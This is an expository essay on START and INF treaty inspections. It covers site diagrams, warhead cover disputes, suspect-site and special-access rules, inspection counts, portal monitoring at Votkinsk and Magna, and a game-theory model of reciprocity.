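A data update inspection under START checked a base's latest declaration. As in an INF short-notice inspection, the escort first gave the inspectors a count of the treaty items present and a site diagram marked with their locations. The inspectors then went around the base to confirm that each item was at its marked location and that there were no others.

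The diagrams caused arguments because their boundaries determined where inspectors could go. The State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the earliest in a collection of American statements to the treaty commission, records an American question about railway tracks outside the boundary of the missile train base at Bershet', in Russia. The United States dropped the matter on the understanding that Russia would not keep missiles or their support equipment on those tracks.

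The statement also explains that a diagram did not have to show a building large enough for a missile if the host did not intend to put one there. Inspectors could still enter such a building. The diagram therefore showed what the host had declared, but not necessarily every place a missile could be hidden.

The treaty's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* sets out how inspectors checked each kind of object. They could view and measure an uncovered missile, but the escort chose the measuring points. The escort had to show them the whole interior of any building big enough to hold a missile. The host could prove that a launch canister was empty by removing an end cap.

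But if the host said that a canister held a missile, the inspectors could only view and measure the outside, with no general right to open it. They relied on its dimensions and, for a mobile ICBM, the serial number. This was weaker evidence of the contents than the INF neutron test, but START inspectors had less need for such a test at SS-25 bases because the SS-20s were gone.

At a base for road-mobile missiles, inspectors measured the garages to make sure they could not hold more launchers than declared. This check limited what the base could shelter after the inspectors left, as well as what it held that day. Inside the garages, the inspectors could also read the missiles' serial numbers.

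At a silo base, inspectors could ask the host to open silos it had declared empty, then look inside for a missile or a first stage. Silos declared full stayed closed during a data update inspection. Inspectors had little reason to open them, since START already counted each one as holding a missile with its full number of warheads. The team did the rest of its work at the base's maintenance facility, where spare missiles were likely to be.

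As under the INF Treaty, inspectors could also watch the exits and search departing vehicles large enough to carry a treaty item. The host could let them measure the cargo space to check whether it was too small to hold one, or open the vehicle for them to look inside. Even a lorry carrying a declared missile could leave once the inspectors had checked and counted the missile. The base could therefore keep working, and the inspectors knew that no treaty item had left uncounted.

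### Bomber bases and the temporary exemption

At air bases, inspectors had to tell different kinds of bomber apart. START counted a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, and most American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten. Inspectors looked for the fittings under the wings that held these cruise missiles. In 1996 the State Department said that an extra pair of fittings on some B-52s was for electronic instruments, and offered to let inspectors who had doubts measure the distance between the fittings.

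START also let a party temporarily exempt an air base from inspection. The United States wanted this right because its heavy bombers flew conventional missions as well as nuclear ones. Without it, a foreign team could have arrived while crews were preparing for a raid, forcing the host to choose between delaying the raid and letting the inspectors watch.

The exemption probably weakened verification only slightly. Bombers are too large to hide from satellites for long, and bases are easy to find. While a base was exempt, its owner had time to change the fittings under the bombers' wings unobserved, but inspectors would have had another chance to find the change once the exemption ended.

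### Checking warheads on a missile

A re-entry vehicle inspection checked whether a single missile carried more warheads than START assigned to its type. START assigned one warhead to the SS-25, for example, and three to the American Minuteman III. Each re-entry vehicle carried one warhead.

The host did not know in advance which missile the team would choose. At a silo base, the inspection went as follows:

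1. The team leader chose a silo, and inspectors used a satellite receiver to compare its coordinates with those in the treaty data.
2. The escort showed the inspectors a place, normally within 50 metres of the silo, from which they could see its upper edge and anything that entered or left the surrounding area.
3. The host opened the silo at a time of its choosing, after telling the team leader.
4. The inspectors watched continuously while the host removed the front section or prepared it for viewing. The escort had to satisfy them that no vehicle or container was taking a re-entry vehicle away.
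5. The host covered the re-entry vehicles, and the inspectors viewed the front section at the silo, in a vehicle or at another place that the host had set aside.

Teams could also ask to see silos that were supposed to be empty. *Russians make history as START draws to end* (Knee, 2009) reports that Russian inspectors at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming could choose sites that had held Peacekeeper missiles, which the base had deactivated by 2005. The base's treaty compliance chief thought finding no missile there mattered as much to the Russians as finding one in an active silo.

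Ten inspections a year could never count a whole arsenal, but they made large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a government had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors chose missiles at random. The chance of picking at least one overloaded missile in a year would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Over three years and 30 inspections, the chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads would be about 96 percent. If only one missile in a hundred had extra warheads, the chance in a year would fall to about 10 percent. The inspections were therefore much more likely to catch cheating on a scale that might have changed the military balance than a few isolated cases.

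This calculation assumes that inspectors would have recognised any overloaded missile they inspected, but their ability to do so depended on the covers.

### The arguments over covers

Covers hid the shape of the re-entry vehicles and the way they sat on the missile, which can reveal a good deal about a warhead's design. Woolf notes that the host could hide the structure and electronics of the front section as long as inspectors could see that it held no more than the maximum number of re-entry vehicles. A missile could have carried fewer without the inspectors knowing, but this did not matter because START counted it as carrying the maximum.

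A loose, bulky cover concealed more sensitive details than a close-fitting one, but it could also hide an extra warhead. Each government tended to think that its own covers were adequate and that the other's were too large or hid too much.

Russian inspectors raised concerns about the Minuteman III. By June 1997 the United States had offered them several more ways to check the missile's front section, according to the State Department. Inspectors could see the lower part of the section through viewing ports while it hung inside a vehicle. Escorts also lifted parts of a safety screen to show the section's whole length, and loosened the cords on the soft covers so that the fabric draped over the re-entry vehicles. This showed roughly how large the re-entry vehicles were and that the covers were not hanging over empty space.

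The United States maintained that its original practice had complied with the treaty and described the extra steps as confidence-building measures. It took a similar position after Russian inspectors questioned how the Air Force had prepared a Peacekeeper missile for viewing at F.E. Warren in April 1997. It gave Russia a photograph of the arrangement and promised to use the same arrangement in future.

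The commission also discussed missiles on submarines. In the Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States reaffirmed that its Trident II missiles carried no more than eight re-entry vehicles and promised not to exceed that number while START lasted. Such a promise could reassure Russia, but inspectors would still need a clear view of the missile.

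The United States complained about the size of Russian covers. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) quotes the State Department's 2005 compliance report, which found them "in some instances" too large to meet the treaty's requirement. Oversized covers were a particular problem on the SS-25, because a single hidden warhead would have doubled the missile's load.

Russia eventually let inspectors measure one of its SS-25 covers at a demonstration. According to a 2007 American statement to the commission, which the Department of Defense keeps online, the assembled cover was 229 centimetres long. Its rear ring was 132 centimetres across on the outside, but the narrowest opening inside the ring was only 87 centimetres.

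The inside measurement was useful because it lowered the limit on the width of any re-entry vehicles under the cover. Three equal circles fit side by side inside a larger circle if each is no more than about 46 percent as wide. An observer who knew only the outside width of 132 centimetres could have supposed that the cover held three re-entry vehicles, each up to 61 centimetres wide at the base. If everything under the cover had to fit through the 87-centimetre opening, the limit was 40 centimetres. The measurement made it much less plausible that the cover held several very small warheads, but did not rule it out.

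In May 2007, Russia agreed to add cover measurements, visual checks and seals to its SS-25 inspections. Seals would have made it harder to replace a measured cover with a different one. The settlement came more than 12 years after START entered into force and less than three years before it expired.

### The inspections from 1995 to 2009

The baseline inspections, which checked the first declarations, began on 1 March 1995 and ran for 120 days. The treaty had scheduled them to start in January, but a commission agreement listed by the Department of Defense changed the inspection periods. Govan compared the baseline to auditing a bank balance, after which inspectors would spot-check the additions and subtractions. American teams entered the former Soviet Union through five points of entry, two in Russia and one in each of the other three successor states. All four states took part in inspections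 in the United States, but Russians did most of the work.

Myers (2010), in *Implementation of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection and Escort Provisions*, gives a total of more than 1,100 inspections over START's 15 years but does not divide it by country or type. Myers directed the Pentagon agency that had taken over inspections in 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States carried out 335 inspections in the first seven years and Russia 243. If the same ratio held to the end, the United States carried out roughly 640 inspections and the other side 460.

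The quotas give a rough idea of what kinds of inspection these were. In seven years, each side could make at most 7 × 28 = 196 inspections under the three quotas. The United States could also make about 65 baseline inspections, and Russia about 36. Even if both sides used all of these, some inspections remain:

- United States: 335 − 196 − 65 = 74
- Russia: 243 − 196 − 36 = 11

At least that many must have been other kinds of inspection, such as checks on the destruction of missiles and bombers or on the closure of bases. The former Soviet states also had more sites, and they had mobile ICBMs whose destruction Americans could inspect. The American lead is therefore not evidence that Russia neglected its inspection rights.

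In 1995 the United States had to explain a missile that Russian inspectors had noticed at the Navy museum in Washington. It was an inert model of a Poseidon submarine missile that had stood there since 1980, and American officials had forgotten to put it on the treaty's list of museum pieces. Another discovery was a training device at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia, which the United States said could not hold or launch a missile.

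Other problems arose because different missiles looked alike. The first stages of the Minuteman I, II and III had the same dimensions, so the United States labeled them to help inspectors tell them apart. Inspectors could not rely on labels if the host wanted to deceive them, but the State Department argued that the dispute over the Minuteman I had no practical consequences because START did not limit the number of these missiles in storage.

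The disputes over Russian mobile missiles were more serious. Russia stopped Americans from measuring the canisters of SS-24s inside their railway launchers. The 2005 compliance report called this a contravention of the inspection rules. By 2002 Russia had agreed to allow a canister on a mobile launcher to be measured once a year for each variant of the SS-25 and each new type of mobile ICBM. The United States accepted this limited arrangement but still claimed a wider right.

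Russia also kept some SS-25s outside the small restricted areas where the treaty required it to base them. It had run short of money to build shelters at two bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola, so it housed nine launchers at each in maintenance buildings. In August 2000 the United States agreed to tolerate this temporarily, provided any warhead inspection there also covered the shelters under construction. The 2005 report still concluded that the practice had violated the treaty.

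The episode suggests, as the Heritage Foundation argued, that Russia could operate mobile missiles for long periods from buildings very unlike their usual shelters. The foundation also took it as evidence that Russia could maintain a secret force, but it is weak evidence for that, because the United States knew where these 18 launchers were and had negotiated access to them.

The next American compliance report, published in July 2010, was more favourable. According to *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010), the report concluded that Russia had observed START's central limits for all 15 years, although some inspection disputes were still open when the treaty expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, called the open issues minor and said the two sides had resolved the most significant disputes, including those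 over warhead inspections on some Russian missiles.

Gottemoeller also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. The 2005 report contradicts this by using the word "violated" about the basing of the SS-25s. The Washington Times (2010) adds that past violations included blocking inspections of warheads on mobile missiles. Gottemoeller's claim that there was no history of cheating on START's central obligations is better supported, since nobody has produced evidence of an overloaded missile. A government that planned to hide warheads might well have obstructed inspections, but so might one that was short of money or anxious about its secrets.

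Russia answered in August 2010 with a list of American violations. It objected that the United States had converted five missile silos at Vandenberg to launch missile defence interceptors, and that nobody could be sure it would not convert its B-1 bombers back to nuclear missions. It also complained, according to The Hindu, that Washington had withheld flight-test data on some Trident II launches by saying the missiles were British.

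In *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis*, Christopher Ford (2010) complains that this document seldom named the treaty provision at issue or explained how the United States had broken it. This is a reasonable criticism of the document's legal argument, but at least one of the concerns it raised had substance. New START banned further conversions of missile silos for interceptors, and American officials said Russian objections were a main reason for the ban.

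### How New START reorganised the inspections

New START replaced START's short-notice inspections with two types. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections at places such as storage sites, repair plants, test ranges and former bases. Because a Type One inspection combined a warhead check with a count of the spare missiles at the same base, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) argues that 18 inspections could do the work of START's 28. It adds that the number of sites open to American inspectors had fallen from about 70 to 35, so inspectors could visit a larger share each year.

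The warhead check also became more exact under New START, which recorded the number of warheads on each missile and required the host to cover each re-entry vehicle separately so that inspectors could count them. START's fixed warhead numbers had become badly misleading by the end. In July 2009 they credited the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon's count under the 2002 Moscow Treaty was below 2,200.

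In return, the new rules allowed less surprise. The host had 24 hours instead of nine to bring inspectors to a site, which the Heritage Foundation criticised as extra time to hide things. According to Myers, only one team could be in a country at a time, whereas START allowed four American teams in Russia at once. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

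## START suspect-site inspections and requests to visit unlisted places

START's inspections of declared bases could show whether a base held the missiles it was supposed to have, but not whether the Soviet Union was building others it had not declared. The United States tried to narrow this gap for mobile ICBMs with suspect-site inspections of the three facilities on each side's list. Anywhere else, it could only request a special-access visit, which the host could refuse.

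### The fear of secret assembly

Before a mobile ICBM reached a base, one large plant had to fill its motor cases with solid fuel, and another had to join the stages and seal the missile in its canister. American monitors at the gate of the Votkinsk plant counted the SS-25s that came out. A government that wanted uncounted missiles would therefore have had to assemble them elsewhere. A factory or depot that handled big rockets would have been convenient because it already had the cranes, rail connections and trained workers.

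Inspectors looked for a complete mobile ICBM, its first stage, or the solid-fuel motor of that stage. According to the American commentary that FAS keeps online, secret assembly was impossible without these items. The first stage is the largest part of the missile and the hardest to hide. Upper stages did not count, so a plant could have made second and third stages for an illegal missile and still passed inspection.

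None of these items was supposed to be at a listed facility. A plant that lawfully made first-stage motors for the SS-25 would have failed every inspection, so listing it would have made no sense. The inspections suited places that could have assembled mobile missiles but had no legal reason to hold the main parts.

### The six facilities

Two Federation of American Scientists fact sheets from December 1997, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the Former Soviet Union* and *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*, name the facilities. Neither includes the governments' reasons for choosing these six, so the last column of the table is an inference from the work done at each place.

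| Facility | Work | Likely reason for listing it |
|---|---|---|
| Petropavlovsk, Kazakhstan | Had built SS-23 missiles | Experience with solid-fuel missiles on road launchers |
| Bershet', Russia | Not stated; missile bases stood nearby | Mobile missiles were already in the area |
| Zlatoust, Russia | Built missiles for submarines | Equipment for assembling large missiles |
| Aerojet, Sacramento, California | Made rocket motors | Ability to make large solid-fuel motors |
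| Hercules Plant #1, Magna, Utah | Made rocket motors, including the Pershing II's | Ability to make large solid-fuel motors |
| Hill Air Force Base, Utah | Repaired Minuteman II and III missiles | Equipment for taking large missiles apart and putting them together |

In 1988 Reagan wanted a list mainly of plants that produced solid-fuel motors. Aerojet and Hercules fitted that description, but Hill was a repair depot, and Petropavlovsk and Zlatoust were better known for whole missiles.

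Bershet' is the hardest site to explain. The State Department's collection of American statements to the treaty commission mentions a base for missile trains there and another for silo missiles. Both were declared and open to data update inspections, so the suspect-site facility was presumably separate.

### Joining and leaving the list

The protocol's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, gave two ways for a facility to join the list after the treaty entered into force:

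- It began to produce land- or submarine-based missiles at least as large as one of its owner's mobile ICBMs, and the other side did not already have monitors at its gate. The two sides could agree to make an exception.
- The other side had stopped monitoring its gate.

In both cases the owner had to announce the change, so neither rule let a government add a place to the list because it suspected something there. If American satellites had photographed what looked like missile parts going into a tractor factory, the factory would have stayed off the list, because a government building missiles in secret would have been very unlikely to announce it.

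The second rule soon applied to Pavlohrad, a Ukrainian plant that had assembled the SS-24. Americans began monitoring its gate in January 1995 and left in May, after the United States and Ukraine agreed to make it a suspect site instead. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which took over American inspections in 1998, confirms that the plant was subject only to suspect-site inspections afterwards.

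Monitors had watched the plant's gate at all hours. The new arrangement allowed two 24-hour visits a year, which covered about half of one percent of the time. This reduction made sense only because the plant had stopped making mobile missiles, and restarting production would have taken far longer than a day.

The parties could remove a facility from the list only by agreement in the treaty commission. They could have done so without a special provision, but according to FAS the United States wanted the protocol to mention removal, to make clear that a facility need not stay on the list forever. A facility that no longer met the criteria was supposed to be removed.

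### The inspection

The protocol allowed suspect-site inspections from 19 May 1995, 165 days after START entered into force. An early change to the timetable delayed the first data update inspections by 40 days but did not affect this date.

When the team arrived at the point of entry, the host did not yet know the site or the type of inspection. The team leader named both at the same time, and the host then had nine hours to bring the team to the site. For a data update inspection at a base for road-mobile missiles, the host had 24 hours because the launchers needed time to return.

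As under the INF Treaty, the choice of airport could reveal where inspectors were going. The 1997 fact sheet lists only five inspectable places in Kazakhstan, and Almaty was the country's only point of entry. If Almaty served just those five, the authorities could have warned staff at Petropavlovsk as soon as a team announced a flight to Almaty.

A listed facility was not supposed to have any missiles, so the usual movement restrictions there applied to vehicles, containers, canisters and covered objects big enough to hide one of the three items.

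Inspectors had the right to search the entire site unless the two governments had agreed otherwise to deal with an unusual situation. The National Reconnaissance Office had wanted a much narrower scope, with each request naming a single building. Inspectors could stand at a building's exits before and during the search so nobody could remove a motor unnoticed.

A diagram from the host set the site's boundary, as at declared bases. Each government had to provide these diagrams within 30 days of signing the treaty, according to the data memorandum's rules as published by the Federation of American Scientists. The boundaries could change later, as when a June 1997 statement in the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements* altered the boundary of the Sacramento facility.

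Each side could carry out only one suspect-site inspection at a time and no more than two a year at any one facility. A team could not inspect the same facility twice on one trip.

### What an inspection cost the inspecting side

With Pavlohrad on the list, the United States had four suspect sites to choose from. Because these visits came out of the shared quota of 15, one to each would have left it 11 data update inspections for several dozen declared sites. If it had used its full right of two visits to each, it would have had

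15 − (4 × 2) = 7

Both governments had good reason to use their right to suspect-site inspections sparingly. A government planning to cheat knew years in advance which halls the inspectors could enter, so an inspection would probably have found no missiles there. In a data update inspection, by contrast, the team could count missiles and perhaps find that the declared number was wrong.

At Hill Air Force Base, a suspect-site inspection could be a poor use of the inspection quota. The base was a suspect site, but it also had a repair facility open to data update inspections, during which Russian inspectors could count Minuteman missiles and look for mobile ICBMs, first stages and first-stage motors. Wherever the two inspection areas overlapped, inspectors could do everything on a data update inspection that they could do on a suspect-site inspection, and both types counted equally against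 the quota.

But the right could deter cheating even if nobody used it. Suppose that a listed factory had illegal parts on the premises on half the days of the year. Two inspections on random days would have had a 75 percent chance of coinciding with them:

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

The host could have improved its chances of avoiding detection by clearing the factory whenever the other side announced a team, as it could at an INF base. But doing this for every team, whatever its destination, would have made an assembly line very hard to run. Assembling the missiles somewhere else would have been easier, so at best the list kept a cheater from using the most convenient buildings.

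### How inspectors confirmed that something was absent

The expected number of missiles at a suspect site was zero. A Federation of American Scientists commentary on the protocol's annexes describes the inspectors' task as confirming that the three items were absent. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors searched buildings and canisters in the same way as at a declared base.

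Inspecting containers and covered objects inside a building could take more steps. The escort could first let inspectors measure a container. If it was big enough, the escort opened it, and removed the contents if inspectors still could not identify them. For a covered object, the escort let inspectors measure it or removed as much of the cover as necessary.

The escort usually chose the method, so he or she could start by measuring with a tape and keep small rooms closed. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed an American team to bring five 30-metre tape measures and ten 3-metre ones.

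The inspectors were looking for missile parts, not general signs of missile production. Empty cradles shaped to hold an SS-25, for example, would not have counted as one of the three items. The team could have asked for an explanation and a photograph and recorded both in its report, but it would still have confirmed that the building held no missile.

### The 97 percent rule and an example

Under START, inspectors could search a space only if each of its dimensions was at least 97 percent of the item's corresponding dimension. The 1989 INF agreement had set the threshold at 99 percent, so START let inspectors search slightly smaller spaces.

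The U.S. State Department's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* gives the size to use for the SS-25 as 7.4 metres long and 1.80 metres in diameter. It lists these figures for inspections of declared sites, but the protocol used the same formula for suspect sites. The thresholds are therefore

7.4 × 0.97 ≈ 7.18 metres long

1.80 × 0.97 ≈ 1.75 metres wide and high

The spaces in the next table are invented.

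| Space | Length | Width | Height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping container A | 7.3 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | Escort must show the contents |
| Shipping container B | 6.1 m | 2.4 m | 2.6 m | Too short to search |
| Storage tunnel | 40 m | 1.6 m | 2.2 m | Too narrow to search |
| Workshop with a large door | 30 m | 12 m | 8 m | Escort must show the interior |
| Workshop with a door 1.2 m wide | 30 m | 12 m | 8 m | No search, because the item cannot get in |

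Container A is slightly shorter than the item it is supposed to be able to hold, but it is still subject to inspection because of the 3 percent margin. Container B is about the size of a standard short shipping container, so a factory could fill its yard with containers like it and inspectors would have no right to open any of them.

The rule also had a gap, because a room 7 metres long and 6 metres wide fell below the length threshold even though a cylinder 7.4 metres long and 1.8 metres in diameter would just fit in it diagonally. Such a room might have held one motor, but a missile could not have been assembled there, so the gap mattered little.

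When two missiles had different shapes, inspectors had to compare a space with each of them separately. At declared sites they later had to consider a newer Russian missile, the RS-12M Variant 2, which was listed as 6.9 metres long and 1.86 metres in diameter and had thresholds of about 6.69 and 1.80 metres. A container 7 metres long and 1.78 metres wide was exempt because it was too short for the SS-25 part and too narrow for the newer missile. If inspectors had combined the shorter threshold length with the smaller threshold diameter, they would have had to open it.

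The Peacekeeper, about 2.3 metres across, was the only US missile that START treated as mobile for such purposes. Soviet and later Russian inspectors therefore probably had to use larger size thresholds than the Americans and had fewer spaces to search. This would also explain how Hill could be a suspect site while it was full of Minuteman stages, which were narrower, lawful and not what the inspectors had come to rule out.

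### A euphemism for the rocket motor

The 7.4-metre threshold is the length of the SS-25's first-stage motor, the fuel-filled case with a dome at each end. The complete first stage is longer because it also has a nozzle and connecting parts. American negotiators worried that a plant might send a partly built stage to a secret assembly site. If the threshold had been the length of the complete stage, the motor could have travelled in a shorter container that inspectors would not have been allowed to open.

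The Soviet delegation accepted this in substance and agreed to name first-stage motors among the items inspectors could look for. But according to FAS, it said that for political reasons it could not let the treaty state that the parties were inspecting for motors, since START did not limit their number. The negotiators therefore based the size rule on "the agreed percentage" of the first stage's length. The treaty does not specify the percentage because the Soviet side would not confirm which figure would be low enough to include the motor.

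The American commentary calls the phrase a "euphemism". The two sides agreed to display the first stages of the SS-25 and the Peacekeeper so that inspectors could measure them from one end dome to the other, and then put the dimensions in an annex. This gave inspectors the length they needed without a euphemism and let the Soviet Union avoid an awkward sentence.

### How often the two sides used the right

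The public record does not show how many suspect-site inspections either side carried out, or whether there were any. The published totals for START combine all types of inspection, and suspect-site inspections shared a quota with data-update inspections, so nobody can work out the number by subtraction. START also bound inspectors to secrecy, as the INF Treaty had.

The limits give a maximum for the number of suspect-site inspections. With three American facilities on the list and two visits a year to each, Russian inspectors could have made no more than 3 × 2 × 15 = 90 in START's 15 years. American inspectors could have made no more than 120, even if four facilities had been open throughout. The combined maximum of 210 is less than a fifth of the more than 1,100 inspections the two sides carried out, and the competition with data update inspections suggests that the real number was far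 lower.

The State Department's collection of American statements from December 1995 to December 2000 on disputes taken to the treaty commission contains no complaint about a search at a listed suspect site. This could mean that the two sides carried out few such inspections, or that the inspections went smoothly.

Neither government is known to have accused the other of secretly assembling mobile ICBMs at a listed facility. The lack of known accusations is only weak evidence about secret production elsewhere. New START, which had no separate limit on mobile ICBMs, did not continue the suspect-site inspections.

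### Why Bershet' came off the list

The U.S. Department of Defense lists an agreement by the treaty commission to remove Bershet' from the facilities open to suspect-site inspection. The list gives only the agreement's title and number, 51, without a date or a reason. The commission signed agreement number 44 in December 2000, so the removal probably came later.

The most likely explanation is a change in what happened at Bershet'. By June 2006 Russia was using a facility there to dispose of SS-25s, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Closing Plenary Statement Regarding Closed Containers at Bershet'* (2006). SS-25 first stages were therefore lawfully at Bershet', and data update inspections covered them. If this was the same facility, or took over its site, a search to confirm that there were no first stages would have been pointless. Data update inspections were also a stronger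 check, because the Americans could compare the stages with a declaration.

Under the 2006 statement, Russia would give the Americans photographs of the containers it used for SS-25 first stages. Before sending a stage to Bershet', it would mark the outside of the container with the serial number of the missile the stage came from. When inspectors arrived, they would get a list of the containers. Instead of searching to confirm an absence, they would compare each container with the photographs and the list. If everything matched, they would not record an ambiguity merely because the containers had stayed closed.

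This was a practical compromise, probably reached after inspectors objected to closed containers. A number on the outside of a container does not prove what is inside, and the United States reserved its right to have a container opened if inspectors could not identify it.

### Asking to visit an unlisted place

If the United States had discovered signs of missile assembly at an unlisted factory, it would have had to go through the treaty commission to request a visit. Its inspectors could not have named the factory at an airport and expected to be there nine hours later. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* sets out the procedure.

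A government began by requesting a special session of the commission to discuss an "urgent concern" about compliance. It had to describe the concern and the kind of weapon involved, and propose a date and location for the session. It could also propose a way to resolve the matter, such as a "visit with special right of access" to the site of the suspected activity.

The other government had seven days to reply, the same time the National Reconnaissance Office had wanted to consider each request. It could accept the proposed date for the session or choose another up to ten days later. It could agree to the visit, suggest different terms, or offer another way to settle the question. If the two sides agreed on a solution at once, they could skip the session. Otherwise the session could last no more than 30 days, a limit meant to stop either side from stalling, according to the commentary from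 the Federation of American Scientists.

The protocol required a government to reply to a request and attend a session, but a visit took place only if both sides agreed to it. A government could therefore refuse, although the protocol did not explicitly state a right to do so. The two sides also had to agree on the procedures for each visit, but they could use the ordinary inspection rules.

In some respects this right was broader than suspect-site inspection. It covered compliance with the whole treaty, so a government could raise a concern about bombers or submarine missiles as well as mobile ICBMs. Reagan's 1988 proposal had restricted visits to government property, but the treaty did not. It also set no yearly limit on requests, although the National Reconnaissance Office had wanted one. The two governments could allow each other to make such broad requests because each had the right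 to refuse them.

After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States could make a request about Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia or Ukraine, and each of those four could make one about the United States but not about the other three.

### Nine hours or seven weeks

Suppose the United States asked on 1 March for a session on 11 March. Russia had to reply by 8 March and could postpone the session until 21 March. The session could then continue until about 20 April. That is 50 days after the request, compared with nine hours at a listed site, and inspectors still might not have had permission to visit the site.

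| | Listed suspect site | Unlisted place |
|---|---|---|
| Could the host refuse? | No | Yes |
| Deadline for getting inspectors there | 9 hours after they name it | None |
| Movement restrictions | Within 1 hour of the naming | Only if both sides agree |
| Search procedures | Fixed in the treaty | Agreed for each visit |
| Yearly limit | 2 at each facility, within the quota of 15 | None |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the special-access visit, because the nine hours started only once the team was in the country, while the 50 days include all the diplomacy. A government with nothing to hide could also have agreed to a visit within days.

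But a government with something to hide could have used the whole seven weeks to remove it. The lack of movement restrictions would have helped as much as the delay, because the government could have driven missiles away on the day the request arrived. The other side would have had to rely on its satellites to notice. Removing an assembly line would have taken longer and might have left marks that satellites or inspectors could see. Even so, inspectors who found an empty building after seven weeks would have learned little.

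The procedure was more useful for getting a formal answer, because the other government had to respond to a specific accusation within a week and could not refuse to discuss it.

There is no public record that any of the governments requested a special-access visit. They could still have made requests, because the commission's work was confidential and an agreed visit could have taken place without a session. A refusal would have been harder to keep secret, because American critics of START eagerly collected Russian violations, and a refusal to let inspectors into a suspected missile factory would have been a much stronger example than an oversized warhead cover. The most serious disputes that became public, over those covers and over where Russia kept some of its SS-25s, concerned bases that inspectors could already visit.

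## How far reciprocity explains the record, and what happened when it failed

From 1988 until 2020, American, Soviet and later Russian inspectors usually got into the places they had a right to enter. One explanation is reciprocity. Each government was both inspector and host, so a government that obstructed foreign inspectors put its own inspectors' access at risk. This explanation combines four mechanisms:

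- Both sides had the same rights, so neither could easily complain that the treaty favoured the other.
- Each side feared that the other would retaliate in kind.
- The two hosts bore roughly balanced costs.
- Inspectors and escorts developed working habits that kept small problems small.

Portal monitoring shows all four most clearly, because inspectors and hosts dealt with each other at the factory gates every day for 13 years.

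### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

*A Status Report on INF Inspections* says the Americans "particularly" insisted on resident monitors during the negotiations. They wanted access to Votkinsk, and in November 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported that this demand might bring Soviet monitors to an American plant that made parts for a missile outside the treaty.

The United States had no equivalent of Votkinsk, because it did not assemble any missile that resembled a banned one. The negotiators therefore agreed that a country in this position would open a former missile plant instead. According to Harahan, the United States offered Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna "for reasons of reciprocity", although the plant had stopped making Pershing II motors in June 1987. The negotiators also agreed that both sides would lose the right to monitor if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union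 went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled banned ones.

At Magna, Soviet inspectors patrolled a two-mile fence and watched 400 to 500 vehicles leave each week. Anything large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II had to pass them on a specially built road, where they measured it with a tape and a rod. At Votkinsk, the Americans patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and worked in pairs. Eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened for inspection. Both sides had the right to install X-ray equipment and vehicle scales, but the Soviets chose not to use X-rays at Magna and the Americans chose not to use scales at Votkinsk.

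Harahan writes that reciprocity complicated portal monitoring more than any other kind of INF inspection, because hosts at each plant had to consider how their decisions would affect the other plant. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, Utah, so the two American commanders, Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell, often flew there after a tour at Votkinsk to see the conditions. In everyday matters, the possibility of retaliation mostly led the two sides to compare housing, transport and building schedules.

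The two governments also matched each other's spending on housing fairly closely. Each host built the inspectors' permanent housing, and the inspecting side paid for it. The United States built a $1.6 million apartment complex near Magna with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and Soviet crews built three dormitories and an office building at Votkinsk. The Americans moved into their housing in early April 1989, about two weeks before the Soviets did.

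Life at the two plants was less equal. Soviet inspectors in Utah went to sports events and spoke at local clubs and a church, though they could not visit private homes. Votkinsk had been closed to foreigners, as the former American inspector Justin Lifflander notes in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (2012). Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived there in 1991, wrote that inspectors had to ask permission a full day ahead to leave their compound of about 2.5 acres, and that their hosts often refused.

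Still, the inspectors and hosts got on well. The first Soviet team delayed starting work at Magna until 5 July 1988 because of the American national holiday. In June 1989 more than 200 people came to an open house at the American compound in Votkinsk. The American ambassador, Jack Matlock, told the guests that "conscientious fulfillment of one treaty breeds trust". Less than nine months later, the two sides had their most serious dispute at the plant.

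### A model of reciprocal inspection

A simple repeated game can illustrate when reciprocity should keep inspections going. The numbers are invented.

In each period, two governments can inspect each other. A government gains v from inspecting and loses c from being inspected. If it obstructs the other side's inspectors, it still gains v in that period and avoids losing c, but the other side then ends all access for good, so both governments get nothing from then on. A government gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the current one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

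A government that always hosts gets

(v − c) + δ(v − c) + δ²(v − c) + … = (v − c) / (1 − δ)

A government that obstructs gets v once. Hosting therefore pays if

(v − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ v, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/v

If c = 3 and v = 5, the threshold is 0.6. A government with δ = 0.7 gets 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 from hosting and 5 from obstructing, so it hosts. With δ = 0.5, it gets 2/0.5 = 4 from hosting, so it obstructs. The next table shows what happens if hosting becomes more burdensome or inspecting becomes less useful.

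| Cost of hosting (c) | Gain from inspecting (v) | Minimum δ for hosting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 5 or more | 5 | Hosting never pays |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 or less | Hosting never pays |

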